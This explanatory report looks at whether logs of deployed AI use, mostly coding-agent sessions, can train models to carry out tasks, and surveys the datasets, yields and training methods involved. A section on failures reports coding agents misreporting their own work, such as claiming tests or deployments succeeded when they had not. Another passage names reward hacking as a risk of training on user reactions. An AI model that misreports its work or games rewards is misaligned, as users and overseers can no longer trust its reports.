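# Records of AI Use as Training Data: Can Deployment Teach AI to Carry Out Tasks?

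## What do AI models lack that records of their use might supply?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. So do AI agents, which are models that can use software tools to do things like edit a file or fill in a form. Developers have trained these models mostly on web pages, books and program code that people wrote for other people. Widespread use of AI products creates a different source of data. Suppose an analyst has an agent build a spreadsheet, corrects its tax formula and sends the file to a client. The company that runs the product can store the request, each step the agent took, and the correction. Some forecasters think that most further progress outside programming depends on records like these. Others expect developers to need few of them, or to gather enough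 within months.

Deployment is the use of an AI system by customers or staff on tasks they want done. Interaction data is everything a company records during that use: requests, the system's steps, corrections and reactions. An execution record is a step-by-step record of a person or system carrying out a task, not a description of the task or its finished product. Interaction data can contain execution records, and the question is whether those can teach a model to do the work.

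### How developers train a model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model learns to predict text and other data that the developer has collected in bulk (the corpus). After each prediction, the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to make the right continuation more likely. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data, often example requests with good responses. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) group both stages as learning from demonstrations and contrast them with learning from experience, which happens in reinforcement learning. There, the model tries things, and the training program adjusts it towards whatever earns a higher score (the reward).

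Developers provide the score by building training environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and automatic scoring. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the news site Transformer, compares them to videogames such as Pokémon, in which a model could catch creatures, fight and trade, and earn points based on the results, over potentially billions of rounds. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, mastered chess this way in four hours of training. An environment for office work might contain a copy of an email program and a script that checks whether the invoice reached the right person.

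Data is on-policy when it comes from the version of the model that the developer is now training. A model's attempts inside a training environment are on-policy, but human experts' demonstrations and logs of last year's model at work are not.

### Four kinds of data about one task

Suppose an analyst has to project a retailer's revenue, costs and cash for the next five years by building a financial model, which is a spreadsheet of linked formulas.

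The web has plenty of advice on this, such as keeping the assumptions on their own sheet, never typing a number into the middle of a formula, and checking that the balance sheet balances. Pretraining on such text makes a language model better at producing similar text, so it can advise the analyst quite well.

A finished file holds more, including the actual formulas, so a learner can pick up the usual layout and how one line feeds another. But it doesn't show the order of the work or the reasons for the analyst's choices. A learner can't see that the analyst started from the number of new stores, found two different figures for rent in the annual report and had a reason for picking one, or spent an hour looking for a minus sign that kept the balance sheet from balancing.

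An execution record shows which documents she opened, which cells she filled in and in what order, the error, and her search for it. A developer can train a model to predict the next action from the state of the spreadsheet so far, just as pretraining teaches it to predict the next word. But a model trained this way learns to copy the misplaced minus sign as readily as the repair, because the record alone does not mark either as good or bad.

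An outcome signal is evidence, in the record or alongside it, of whether the analyst did the task well. For example, her manager might accept the file or return it with a note, or a lender might complain three weeks later that the debt schedule is wrong. The developer can use this evidence to keep good records and discard bad ones, or turn it into a reward. The signal may still mislead, since managers sometimes accept spreadsheets they have not checked.

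### Writing about work and records of work

In his May 2026 essay *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, claims that for most tasks in the economy, pretraining data contains description, commentary and advice but no record of the task being done. He sees a large gap between predicting text about a task and predicting the text or actions that perform it. His claim about the data is one premise of a longer argument that AI cannot become superhuman across the board without wide deployment.

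Reed illustrates this with the board game Dominion. The game is popular enough that there is a lot of strategy advice online, and Claude, Anthropic's model, writes persuasively about it, but Reed says Claude is not great at playing it. He attributes this to training that aimed for advice that looks good rather than strategies that win. He thinks training language models for most jobs is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

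Reed makes an exception for coding. A program is text, so the code that programmers left on the internet is the work itself, and a model that correctly predicts the next line has written it. He qualifies this in a footnote, noting that superb coding agents still cannot be hired outright as software engineers.

Coding is not as clear an exception as he suggests. Much of the code on the web is a finished product, closer to the analyst's completed file than to a record of how she produced it. A computer can also run a program and check the result, and some of the progress in coding may come from such checks and would have come even with a smaller corpus. Cook and colleagues cite work by Piterbarg and others (2025) in which training on sequences of edits improved the code that models wrote, which hints that records of the process help even in coding. Those sequences were synthetic, however, so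 a developer can sometimes generate the missing steps without recording anyone's work.

Reed measured none of this. He calls his claim about company data partly a guess, and he gives no win rates for Dominion. As an illustration, he asks how far AI coding would have come with today's talent and computing power if the internet had never existed. He guesses that it would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and that most other tasks are in that position now.

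Researchers have observed this gap, mostly in games. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "knowing-doing gap" in which a model writes the correct algorithm for a problem in working Python and then fails to execute it. Models that play a few moves of a board game against themselves may let pieces appear or vanish between turns. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) includes an agent that kept written notes on strategy. In a game about trapping a cat, its notes already included the principle of containing the cat across the whole board, but the agent still did not act before the cat got near the edge. In another game, the notes included rules about corners and mobility (how many legal moves a player will have left), but the final score was still 11 to 25.

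Two other studies examined models' internal representations. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) used games with hidden information and found that the models' internal representations of the hidden state were substantially more accurate than their verbal reports. However, these representations only weakly influenced the models' moves. Stating a belief about the hidden state in the prompt had a stronger effect on moves but did not consistently improve results. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in small grid worlds described in text.

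These findings support Reed's claim that a gulf exists, but they don't establish its cause. No one in these studies supplied the missing execution records to see whether the gulf closed, and Okcu and colleagues caution that their measurements do not by themselves identify why an agent failed. The models that Sobotka and colleagues tested (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss) are much weaker than the strongest systems of late 2026. Sometimes a tool can solve the problem, since a model that cannot execute its own algorithm can pass it to an interpreter, a program that runs code.

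### Quantity, quality and coverage

"Not enough data" can mean several things. Tom Davidson separates them in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), published in September 2026, and credits the division to Herbie Bradley. (Forethought is a research organisation; Davidson is a senior research fellow there.)

A developer short on quantity needs more data like the data it already has, such as more coding environments at the same level of difficulty. Quality is how well the data demonstrates the skills it already shows, and a developer can improve it by filtering out junk or paying experts for worked solutions to hard math problems. Coverage is whether the data shows a given skill at all. Davidson's examples of missing coverage are operating machines in a factory and building a financial model in Excel step by step (the earlier data contained only finished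 models).

In these terms, Reed's claim is about coverage. He jokes that nobody has a GitHub, the site where programmers share code, for closing a round of venture funding. Ten times as many articles about fundraising, or better-edited ones, would not change that. He applies the same reasoning to sample efficiency, which is how little data a learner needs to acquire a skill. Even a learner a thousand times more efficient gets nothing from a record that does not exist. Davidson agrees that records of most jobs are missing but disagrees about how long it would take to supply them.

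Deployment data could also help most by filling gaps in coverage. For example, an agent working in an insurer's claims system leaves a record of steps that no one has written up for the web. The added quantity of data is a lesser benefit, because records accumulate fastest for common requests, which developers already have the most data on.

Records of use are a mixed source of high-quality examples. Many of the recorded steps are the agent's own, so they show skill it already has, and the customer who corrects them may not be an expert. The outcome signal could raise the quality if it is reliable enough to separate good work from bad. Coverage is also limited, because customers hand over tasks that an AI system can already do tolerably. Tasks it does very badly will leave few records, and most of those will be of failures.

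AI research is a special case because AI developers do it themselves and would not need a customer's permission to record it. Davidson notes that code is abundant, but data that demonstrates good research taste, the sense of which experiments are worth running, is scarce. If skills from reinforcement learning continue to transfer poorly, he expects that developers may need to construct data for most parts of the research process, perhaps by recording researchers' screens.

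### Has better data driven past progress?

Reed also relies on evidence suggesting that data contributed a great deal to the gains in AI that people credit to better algorithms. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) compared two open models. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages with little filtering, and Qwen3 on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and quiz questions aimed at the tests used to evaluate it. Millidge remarks that Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests.

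That was an argument from experience. The experiment came with Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For the years 2019 to 2025 the researchers took a published recipe for building a model and a public body of text typical of each year. They then trained small models on combinations of the two, so that a 2019 design could learn from 2025 text and the reverse. They scored the results on a bundle of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. Their measure was a compute multiplier:

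compute multiplier = (computing the old version needs for a given score) ÷ (computing the new version needs for the same score)

Newer data gave a multiplier of 12.0 over the period, and newer model designs gave one of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, because the sum of a data effect and a model effect accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in scores.

The researchers list several reservations. Their largest training run used 10^19 arithmetic operations, which they call an extremely small scale. Small models have little capacity and gain more from careful data selection than large ones do. Much of the work on model design over those years also went into making huge training runs possible, and a test on small runs does not measure that benefit.

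The twelvefold gain is less direct evidence for execution records than it first appears. Most of the collections were different selections from the same Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, so the gain came largely from improving quality by choosing better among existing text. One collection, The Pile, did widen coverage. It drew on 22 sources, including medical papers, legal opinions, patents and program code, but did much worse than an older and far smaller set of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. This did not surprise the researchers, because the tests were in ordinary English web prose, and patents help little with that. The benefit of new coverage shows up only in tests of the new skill, and this experiment did not test whether models could carry out a job.

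*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers a rival account of past gains. It traces most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs grow. These were the switch to the Transformer, the network design that current language models use, and a new balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. On this account, much of the progress that people credit to a stream of inventions came from the regular growth of computing power. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho thinks both explanations matter, but that the numbers may not fit either one. The rival account relies on an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude of computing. He finds better data a more plausible explanation for why models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute.

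So data has probably accounted for much of the progress in AI models. These experiments don't show that new *kinds* of data will repay their cost as well as better-chosen web text did. Developers are investing in the expectation that they will, though that may be weak evidence. Epoch AI estimates that data-related costs at OpenAI and Anthropic, including training environments, are in the billions of dollars.

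### Can a description stand in for a record?

The most direct challenge to Reed comes from experiments in which models learned to carry out procedures that they had only seen described. Cook and colleagues work with instructions such as the source code of a small function. They write *s* for the instruction, *c* for a context that names it, *x* for an input and *y* for the correct result, and they distinguish two losses, quantities that training pushes down:

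- declarative loss: −log p(*s* | *c*)
- execution loss: −log p(*y* | *c*, *x*)

Here p is the probability that the model assigns. The model gets better at reciting the function from its name as the declarative loss falls, and better at giving the function's result for a particular input as the execution loss falls. In these terms, Reed's complaint is that pretraining lowers the declarative loss for most jobs but barely lowers the execution loss.

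The experiment tests whether lowering one can lower the other. In one version, the model first learns from the code and worked examples of a set of functions. It then gets only the code of new functions, and the researchers test whether it can execute them. In the other version, it first reads the code of all the functions, then gets worked examples for only some of them. The material included made-up arithmetic functions, real programming problems, three invented ciphers and 200 artificial grammars, so the skills tested were narrow and easy to check.

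Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, learned an algorithm about as well from a single piece of code as from 100 worked examples. The models followed instructions learned in training less reliably than when the same text was in the prompt, and they learned algorithms better from code than from plain English.

One finding gives Reed some support. Training a model to predict an instruction did not by itself push it to learn the behaviour. The model also needed examples of other instructions being carried out, from which it learned how descriptions turn into behaviour in general. A developer might therefore need execution records for only a fair sample of tasks, enough to teach that conversion, and could rely on manuals and textbooks for the rest. No one knows whether this would hold for office work, where a manual for calming an angry client, for example, does not specify the behaviour completely,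 as source code does.

Records of AI use are also likely to be skewed, because more of them accumulate for the tasks customers request most often. Web text is skewed in a similar way for ciphers, with many examples of the cipher that shifts each letter by thirteen places and few of other shifts. A model that learns from such examples can become biased too. Learning from the general rule reduced this bias.

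### What counts as interaction data

A record counts as a record of AI use if someone wanted the task done and used a deployed AI system to do it. This includes a customer's session, and also an AI company's engineer fixing a real bug with the company's own model. Reed makes an exception for such internal use, accepting that Anthropic benefits from being its own customer in coding and in some marketing, communications and legal work.

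OpenAI's "Project Mercury" reportedly hired more than 100 former investment bankers to build financial models as training data, according to Forethought. These demonstrations supply the kind of record missing from the spreadsheet example, but no client needs the files or complains when they are wrong, so another paid expert has to judge the work.

Recordings of staff doing their ordinary jobs show work for real clients, but no AI system takes part, so they don't show how a model goes wrong. In a footnote, Reed imagines Anthropic collecting such recordings by building factories and hiring workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. Transformer reports that recordings of experts at work are likely too unstructured for current training methods to use as they are.

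Simulations are the third substitute. A training environment can produce any amount of on-policy data and score every attempt, but the score is only as good as the script that computes it. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for several leading developers, told Transformer that a shortage of human experts holds the work back. His environments for training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in their input need specialists in attacking AI systems, and a limited number are available to hire.

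Any of these substitutes could supply the execution records that the corpus lacks, so the gap alone does not show that developers need deployment. Reed also argues that simulations cannot supply the missing practice, and he adds in a footnote that a scheme using workers with cameras would be so expensive that it would slow progress.

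## What do the records of AI use contain?

Reed expects deployment to supply the practice that simulations cannot. How much it can supply depends on what companies store while people use their products. A chat assistant, a coding agent and an agent that operates a browser each leave a different kind of log.

### What a log captures

NVIDIA's in-house chat assistant, NVInfo, answers employees' questions about topics such as benefits, company policies and the cafeteria menu. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) lists what the system stores for each question: the employee's words, the assistant's rephrasing of them, the documents it found, the prompts and reasoning behind the answer, the answer itself, and the time each step took. Employees can add a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and give a reason. The system also tracks indirect signs of failure, such as a repeated question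 or an abandoned session. These records show in detail how the assistant produced an answer, but not what the employee did with it.

A coding agent's log is closer to an execution record. It holds the developer's requests, the agent's replies and every tool call (a single use of a tool, such as opening a file, changing it or running a command), usually with the result. Programmers also keep their code in a repository, which preserves each saved set of changes, called a commit. A researcher can therefore compare the code before and after a session and see which of the agent's lines the developer kept. Few other kinds of office work leave such a detailed record.

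*cotomi Act* (2026) describes a browser logger that records the pages a user visits, the actions they take and the resulting changes on the page. Logs this detailed are long and hard to interpret. *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (2026) uses recordings of people working at computers, in which the average session lasted 68 minutes and contained about 1,300 events. Learning a task from such a recording first requires working out which events belonged to that task.

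### Three public collections and who is in them

Much of the public research on how people work with coding agents draws on the dataset from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). It consists of coding-agent sessions from volunteers who had installed Entire, an open-source tool that records such sessions. When one of these developers commits code, Entire saves the session record in the same repository. The researchers' software searches GitHub for public repositories with such records and downloads them. By September 2026 the dataset had almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories, with more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls.

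They also measured how much of the agents' code people used. For each session, they replayed the agent's edits in order, tagged every line it wrote, and compared the result with the commit. Of all the lines the agents wrote, 59.4 per cent reached a commit. Agents overwrote some of their own lines, and developers kept 65.4 per cent of those that remained when the agent finished. These figures cover the roughly half of sessions that the researchers could match cleanly to a commit. In the first release, in April 2026, 44.3 per cent of agent code had survived. Agents may have improved since then, but the sample also changed. It included over three times as many repositories and a smaller share of sessions from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

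Survival is a convenient outcome signal because it requires no extra work, but it partly measures how closely people check the code. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, which programmers call vibe coding, 65.0 per cent of its lines survived, against 55.9 per cent where the human and the agent shared the writing. An automatic scanner found that the vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, about three times the rate for shared work. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep more code in these sessions because they scrutinise it less. A developer who trained on every surviving line would therefore reward some code that people kept because they hadn't checked it carefully.

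SWE-chat also overrepresents successful sessions. If someone abandons a session and discards the agent's work, there is no commit, so the log never reaches GitHub. A language model judged the recorded sessions and gave them an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20 per cent of all sessions were missing because they had been abandoned, and each deserved a score of zero, the average across all sessions would be 58.6. The volunteers are early adopters working on public code, and about 16 per cent of the recorded sessions come from Entire's own repository.

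*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) did not need volunteers because it used public logs from GitHub, which runs coding agents on its own machines. A developer assigns an agent a task, and the agent works alone until it submits a pull request, a proposed change that the project can merge or turn down. On public repositories anyone can view the logs, including those of failed runs. The researchers collected 635,886 sessions on 363,624 tasks from 40,565 repositories, dating from May 2025 to September 2026. The sessions contain 28 million tool calls, about 46 each. A session here is one run of the agent, whereas in SWE-chat it is a whole conversation, so it is fairer to compare tasks in AgentLogs with sessions in SWE-chat. AgentLogs has about 20 times as many.

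Dropping the opt-in removes one bias but leaves others. Of the runs for which GitHub recorded an agent, 98.8 per cent used its own Copilot agent, so the dataset contains little evidence about competing products. Only 2.18 per cent of the repositories that the researchers searched had used the service. They could not collect private repositories or sessions on developers' own computers. A developer who hands over a task and leaves the agent to work also has fewer chances to correct it midway. Some corrections appear at the start of the next session, since 29.5 per cent of sessions began when someone mentioned the agent in a comment on a pull request. However, the session record often lacks the comment thread that prompted the session.

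*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) is larger still, but it contains only the agents' results, not the steps they took to reach them. It has 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents opened across 116,211 repositories by August 2025. For 33,596 of these, from more popular projects, it also includes the reviewers' comments and verdicts and the changes to each file. It is less one-sided than SWE-chat because it includes pull requests that projects rejected, but it omits attempts that failed before the agent could submit anything.

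*From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026), a study of how agents read and write technical documents, had to use both SWE-chat and AIDev because SWE-chat contains the steps but not whether a project merged the code, while AIDev contains whether the code was merged but not the steps. AgentLogs links each session to its pull request, so of the three it comes closest to an execution record with an outcome signal.

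AI companies hold far more records than the public collections contain. Richards and colleagues mention a study in which Microsoft researchers analysed 13.5 million Copilot conversations but published only aggregate figures. The public collections are useful for learning what such logs look like, but not for estimating how much training material a large company has.

### What never reaches the log

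Records of AI use often lack the user's reasons for a rating. Shukla and colleagues report that most NVInfo users who rated an answer only clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, and that those who wrote comments sometimes misidentified the cause of the problem.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, give a better idea of how much else is missing. They searched 20,574 coding sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. About 5,800 of the sessions came from SWE-chat. The rest were chat histories that developers had exported to public repositories with another tool, SpecStory. A language model read the sessions and extracted 29,896 possible episodes. A second pass discarded 46 per cent of these because the conversation did not support the claim. In some, the model had criticised the agent by its own standards when the developer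 had not complained. In others, it had guessed about files that were not in the log. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93 per cent of that sample genuine.

Among episodes where something had already gone wrong, the agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38 per cent, misread what the developer wanted in 27 per cent, and misreported its own work in 23 per cent (an episode could count under several headings). These figures don't show how often agents misreport overall. But the agent's closing message is often the only statement in a log about whether a task succeeded, and in some of these episodes the agent claimed that tests or deployments had worked when the developer's next message showed otherwise. It would be unwise to use those closing messages as an outcome signal in training.

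In 27 per cent of episodes, the researchers' labelling model could not identify the cause of the failure from the log. The figure was about half for faulty code, because the cause lay in project files or program behaviour that the log did not contain. In 91 per cent of episodes, the conversation did not show whether anyone fixed the problem. Most of those problems may well have been fixable, since people tend to report failures and rarely write back to confirm a success.

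The records also omit work done outside the chat. If a developer fixes a small bug in their own editor without mentioning it, the records don't show the fix. Tang and colleagues point out that this skews the sample, because users tend to complain when an agent ignores an instruction but may not when it makes a minor coding error. If a company trained its model mainly on complaints, the data would overrepresent the problems that annoy people relative to those they quietly fix.

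Later results are the hardest to recover. The timeline of a pull request can show that a project merged a change after a week of review, but not that the change caused an outage two months later. If an agent had built the analyst's debt schedule, the lender's complaint would arrive in somebody's inbox, and nobody would connect it to the agent's session.

### How many records are usable

Usable yield is the share of collected records that can be used for training after permission, filtering and checking. Most published figures come from researchers building tests for agents, which is in some ways more demanding than building a training set.

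In *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?*, Huang, Du and Lan (2026) kept 206 of 8,866 SWE-chat sessions. They wanted to test whether written guidance distilled from a developer's past sessions would help an agent with that developer's other tasks, so they had to run old tasks again from the beginning. They therefore removed incomplete sessions, sessions whose repository they could not restore to its earlier state, and sessions whose code would not run because it relied on private software packages or missing files. They also removed sessions without substantial edits, including those in which the agent only answered questions, read files or reviewed code, because these left no new code to test. Finally, they needed some sessions to learn from and others to test on, so they dropped every developer with fewer than three remaining tasks, which left 13 developers.

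A training pipeline could keep many of the sessions that these studies threw out. Teaching a model to predict the next step of a session requires the text of the session, but not a working copy of the repository. Requests to explain existing code are the most common specific kind of request in SWE-chat, at 18 per cent of prompts, and a model can reasonably learn from a good explanation even though it changes no files. The three-task minimum matters only for personalisation. A company that trains on its own engineers' sessions also has the private packages that outsiders lack. Losses on this scale are more plausible for reinforcement learning on the old tasks, because the model has to attempt each task afresh and something has to score the attempt. The need for permission further reduces the number of usable records, by an amount that these studies of public data cannot measure.

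Two other groups turned recorded sessions into tasks that a new agent could attempt. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, looked for sessions in public repositories with several genuine user messages and real edits by the agent, and excluded work that depended on live services or private credentials. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, looked for any self-contained piece of work that changed between 100 and 5,000 lines, even if it spanned several sessions.

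| Study | Starting records | Result | Result per 100 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 8,866 public sessions | 206 sessions | 2.3 |
| Wu and colleagues | 11,260 public sessions | 109 tasks | 1.0 |
| Lu and colleagues | 5,851 public sessions | 242 tasks | 4.1 |
| Lu and colleagues | 375 sessions at one company | 56 tasks | 14.9 |

Wu and colleagues' starting records also included 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, which yielded 48 tasks, compared with Lu and colleagues' 242. The yield therefore depends on what the researchers need and how much reconstruction they are willing to do. The company's sessions, which all came from one actively maintained codebase, yielded tasks at more than three times the rate of the public ones. That rate may be closer to what an AI developer would get from a cooperative business customer, though it is a single case.

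A record that passes every filter can still give an inaccurate reward. In 58 per cent of Lu and colleagues' public tasks, the original work had not added or changed any test files, so the researchers had a model write tests to score new attempts. They then examined 30 tasks where a later checking stage had revised these tests, and used another model to judge which solutions were correct. The original tests had rejected 68 per cent of one agent's correct solutions. The revised tests rejected 34 per cent, but they also accepted 24 per cent of the agent's incorrect solutions, up from 8 per cent.

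NVInfo, an assistant that serves more than 30,000 employees, shows what a company gets from ordinary feedback. In a typical week, about 800 employees ask it around 2,000 questions. Over three months they left 1,224 ratings, roughly one for every 20 questions, and 495 were negative. Shukla and colleagues warn that so few volunteers make a biased sample. They also think users report failures more readily than successes, although thumbs-up outnumbered thumbs-down in their own data. Company rules further limited the analysis by restricting the storage of complete questions and answers.

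The team used the negative ratings to look for two faults. One was sending a question to the wrong component. For example, when an employee asked how many vacation days NVIDIA gives in Canada, the assistant consulted its holiday calendar instead of searching the company's policies. A language model flagged 140 cases like this, but only 32 were real errors. The team added corrected versions of those 32 to 729 existing examples and used part of the combined set to fine-tune a small model. The new model was cheaper than the one it replaced, which was almost nine times its size, and it ran in about a third of the time with the same 96 per cent accuracy.

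The other fault was bad rephrasing. The assistant had read RESS, the abbreviation for NVIDIA's Real Estate and Site Services department, as Resource Planning. Staff reviewed 250 of the negative cases by hand, found ten such errors and chose four. A large model then generated 5,000 synthetic examples from those four. Fine-tuning on them raised accuracy from 73.8 to 77.5 per cent on test questions from the same synthetic set. The team used the records mainly to find out what to fix, and the training data came from the generator. The two faults together accounted for less than 9 per cent of the negative ratings.

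### What the records add to pretraining

These logs mostly record the work of AI agents and often miss the work of human experts. In a quarter of SWE-chat sessions, the human wrote all the committed code, while the agent answered questions or helped with debugging. The logs of these sessions contain the agent's searches and explanations, but the human's coding appears only as a finished change. Like the analyst's completed spreadsheet, the finished change doesn't show a learner how the work was done.

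Human expertise is easier to see in corrections. In SWE-chat's Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or objected to its work at about half of all prompts, based on a model's labels. Some objections are informative, as when a user pointed out that the agent had overlooked a data field it could have used. Others only report that a feature is still broken. Lu and colleagues found that 88 per cent of their tasks depended on requirements that the developer had added, clarified or changed after the opening message. They argue that conversations with agents now record the intentions and trade-offs behind code, which used to stay in developers' heads or in scattered review threads.

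Records of AI use contain material that is rare in pretraining data. Web pages have few examples of a model's own mistakes followed by a competent person's response, and few requests as vague as the ones people make at work, with the missing details supplied one at a time.

In a small experiment by Huang and colleagues, the lessons in developers' corrections seemed to be mostly general working habits. Guidance distilled from all 13 developers' sessions raised an agent's average score on held-out tasks from 65.3 to 68.4 out of 100. Guidance from a developer's own sessions did no better than guidance from a randomly chosen colleague in the sample. Personal guidance did best only on tasks for which the developer had at least six related past sessions, and there were just 12 of these. A language model did the scoring, and the guidance went into the agent's prompt without changing its parameters.

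SWE-chat also fits the expectation that people mostly delegate what an agent can already do. The judge gave 87.5 per cent of sessions at least half the maximum score, though this figure is high partly because failures are missing from the data. Such logs can still show a model how to do a familiar task more reliably, and in messier conditions than its training environments provide.

### Beyond programming

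Most of the public evidence comes from programming. SWE-chat, AgentLogs and AIDev are all about code, and so are the sessions that Tang, Wu, Lu and Huang and their colleagues studied. Programmers adopted agents early and publish much of their work, and their repositories preserve the state before and after each change. An insurer's claims department, by contrast, has several reasons to keep its logs private.

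There are large collections of ordinary chat, such as WildChat (2024), which contains a million conversations with ChatGPT. Baumann and colleagues borrowed its method for removing personal details. A chat about a contract or a budget is mostly advice, with no record of anyone carrying it out. NVInfo, which covers several departments of a real company, also answers questions without doing the employees' work.

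No public dataset for any other occupation appears to come close to AgentLogs. The recordings in *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* cover data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, but they total only 42.8 hours, from 38 sessions of 15 tasks. No AI agent takes part, so the recordings don't show anyone correcting one.

*cotomi Act* describes a system designed to learn office work by watching employees use a browser. The part of the evaluation that tested this learning used an AI agent's successful runs on a set of standard test tasks in place of employees' records. The paper notes that real users' records would also contain failures, interruptions and detours, which the system would treat largely as noise. But a detour such as the hour the analyst spent looking for a minus sign may be one of the more useful parts of a recording for someone trying to learn her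 job.

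## How can a model be trained on records of its own use?

The simplest way to train on an AI agent's log is to have the model imitate every step, including the mistakes. Two groups tried this for comparison with their own methods, and both ended up with a worse model.

In two studies, training a model on records of AI use lowered its test scores. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the assistant's replies in real conversations with ChatGPT. The model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares its answers with those of a reference model, fell from 37.9 to 18.9. Some of the replies came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which does worse on many such tests, and users had shown some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal-Universe*,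 trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, on about 35,800 logs of agents working at a command line. The model's average score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks with automatic checks, fell from 47.0 to 36.7 per cent.

A company that trained its newest model on that model's own logs would avoid copying an older model, but it would mostly be teaching the model what it already does. More promising methods use the parts of the record that the agent did not write, such as the user's corrections or the responses of the software it was operating. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, turns users' reactions into a live reward for reinforcement learning. This risks reward hacking, in which the model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Other methods can use stored records instead of live reactions.

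### Imitating the user's final version

In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained the model behind Tencent's CodeBuddy, an assistant that suggests code at the cursor while a programmer types. More than 10,000 people at Tencent Cloud used it each day, making about 273 requests each, or over 2.7 million in total.

They describe each record by three states. C₀ is the starting context, C₁ is the assistant's proposal, and C_N is what the user left in place after any changes. Training should take the model from C₀ to C_N directly:

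L(θ) = average over records of dist(Agent_θ(C₀), C_N)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and dist for any measure of how far the agent's result is from the user's. The edits between C₁ and C_N drop out, so the model does not learn to reproduce the user's false starts. In code completion the agent acts only once, by writing a piece of text, and the objective becomes ordinary fine-tuning:

L(θ) = −Σ log P_θ(C_N | prefix, suffix)

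The prefix and suffix are the code before and after the cursor. The sum is over the tokens of C_N, the short pieces of text that a model predicts one at a time.

Programmers don't announce when they have finished a line, so the software has to infer C_N. It can do this because the editor keeps sending the surrounding code with each new request. The procedure has five steps:

1. When a request arrives, the software treats the code before and after the cursor as two fixed anchors.
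2. It watches the gap between the anchors while the programmer types or accepts suggestions. Once the programmer moves to another file or changes an anchor, it takes whatever is in the gap as the final version.
3. The gap may now hold many lines when a useful suggestion would have been one. A larger language model cuts the text down to the next logical unit, such as a single line or function call, without changing its logic.
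4. A model-based checker removes samples with broken syntax, passwords or personal information. It also removes samples where the context and the final version disagree about whether any code belonged there.
5. The team adjusts the mix. At 50,000 samples, the best ratio was one example of suggesting nothing to ten examples with code, since too many empty examples made the model reluctant to suggest anything. The team also cut back on trivial completions, such as closing brackets, and on text that the model found very surprising, which was often a large pasted block.

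For most of the work they used a fixed set of 50,000 samples, less than 2 per cent of one day's requests, and spent five months refining the procedure. Over that time the acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that users adopted, rose from 25.7 to 35.7 per cent. The starting point was a model fine-tuned on conventional human-written data. Since the number of samples stayed the same, the gains during those months seem to have come from better extraction and selection, and they do not show what happens as the number of records grows.

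A completion model can also raise its acceptance rate by making no suggestion when its confidence is low. This is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the share of users' code that came from the assistant also rose, from 35.2 to 38.3 per cent. But that increase is much smaller, so part of the gain may come from the model choosing better when to make suggestions.

The gains carried over to users outside Tencent, so the model had evidently learned more than one company's habits. These users' acceptance rate was 25.01 per cent with the conventionally trained model and 37.55 per cent with the new one, and the assistant's share of their code rose from 36.05 to 40.58 per cent. Acceptance improved in every programming language listed. For example, it rose from 24.80 to 41.78 per cent in Python and from 28.59 to 38.26 per cent in Java.

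Dong and colleagues tested the effect of data volume separately, using only Python. They trained on between 30,000 and 200,000 samples and scored the results offline with BLEU, which measures how much the model's text overlaps with a reference answer. Scores rose with more data and did not level off, apart from some outliers that the researchers attribute to unstable training. They call user records an "inexhaustible data engine", but the test is weak evidence for that because it covered only a sevenfold range of data in one language. It also didn't measure whether users accepted more suggestions.

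The fine-tuning formula does not include the assistant's proposal, C₁. If CodeBuddy had suggested nothing and the programmer had typed the same line, the training example would have been identical. An ordinary code editor that recorded typing could therefore supply much of this data, and the deployed assistant mainly gives programmers a reason to let their typing be recorded.

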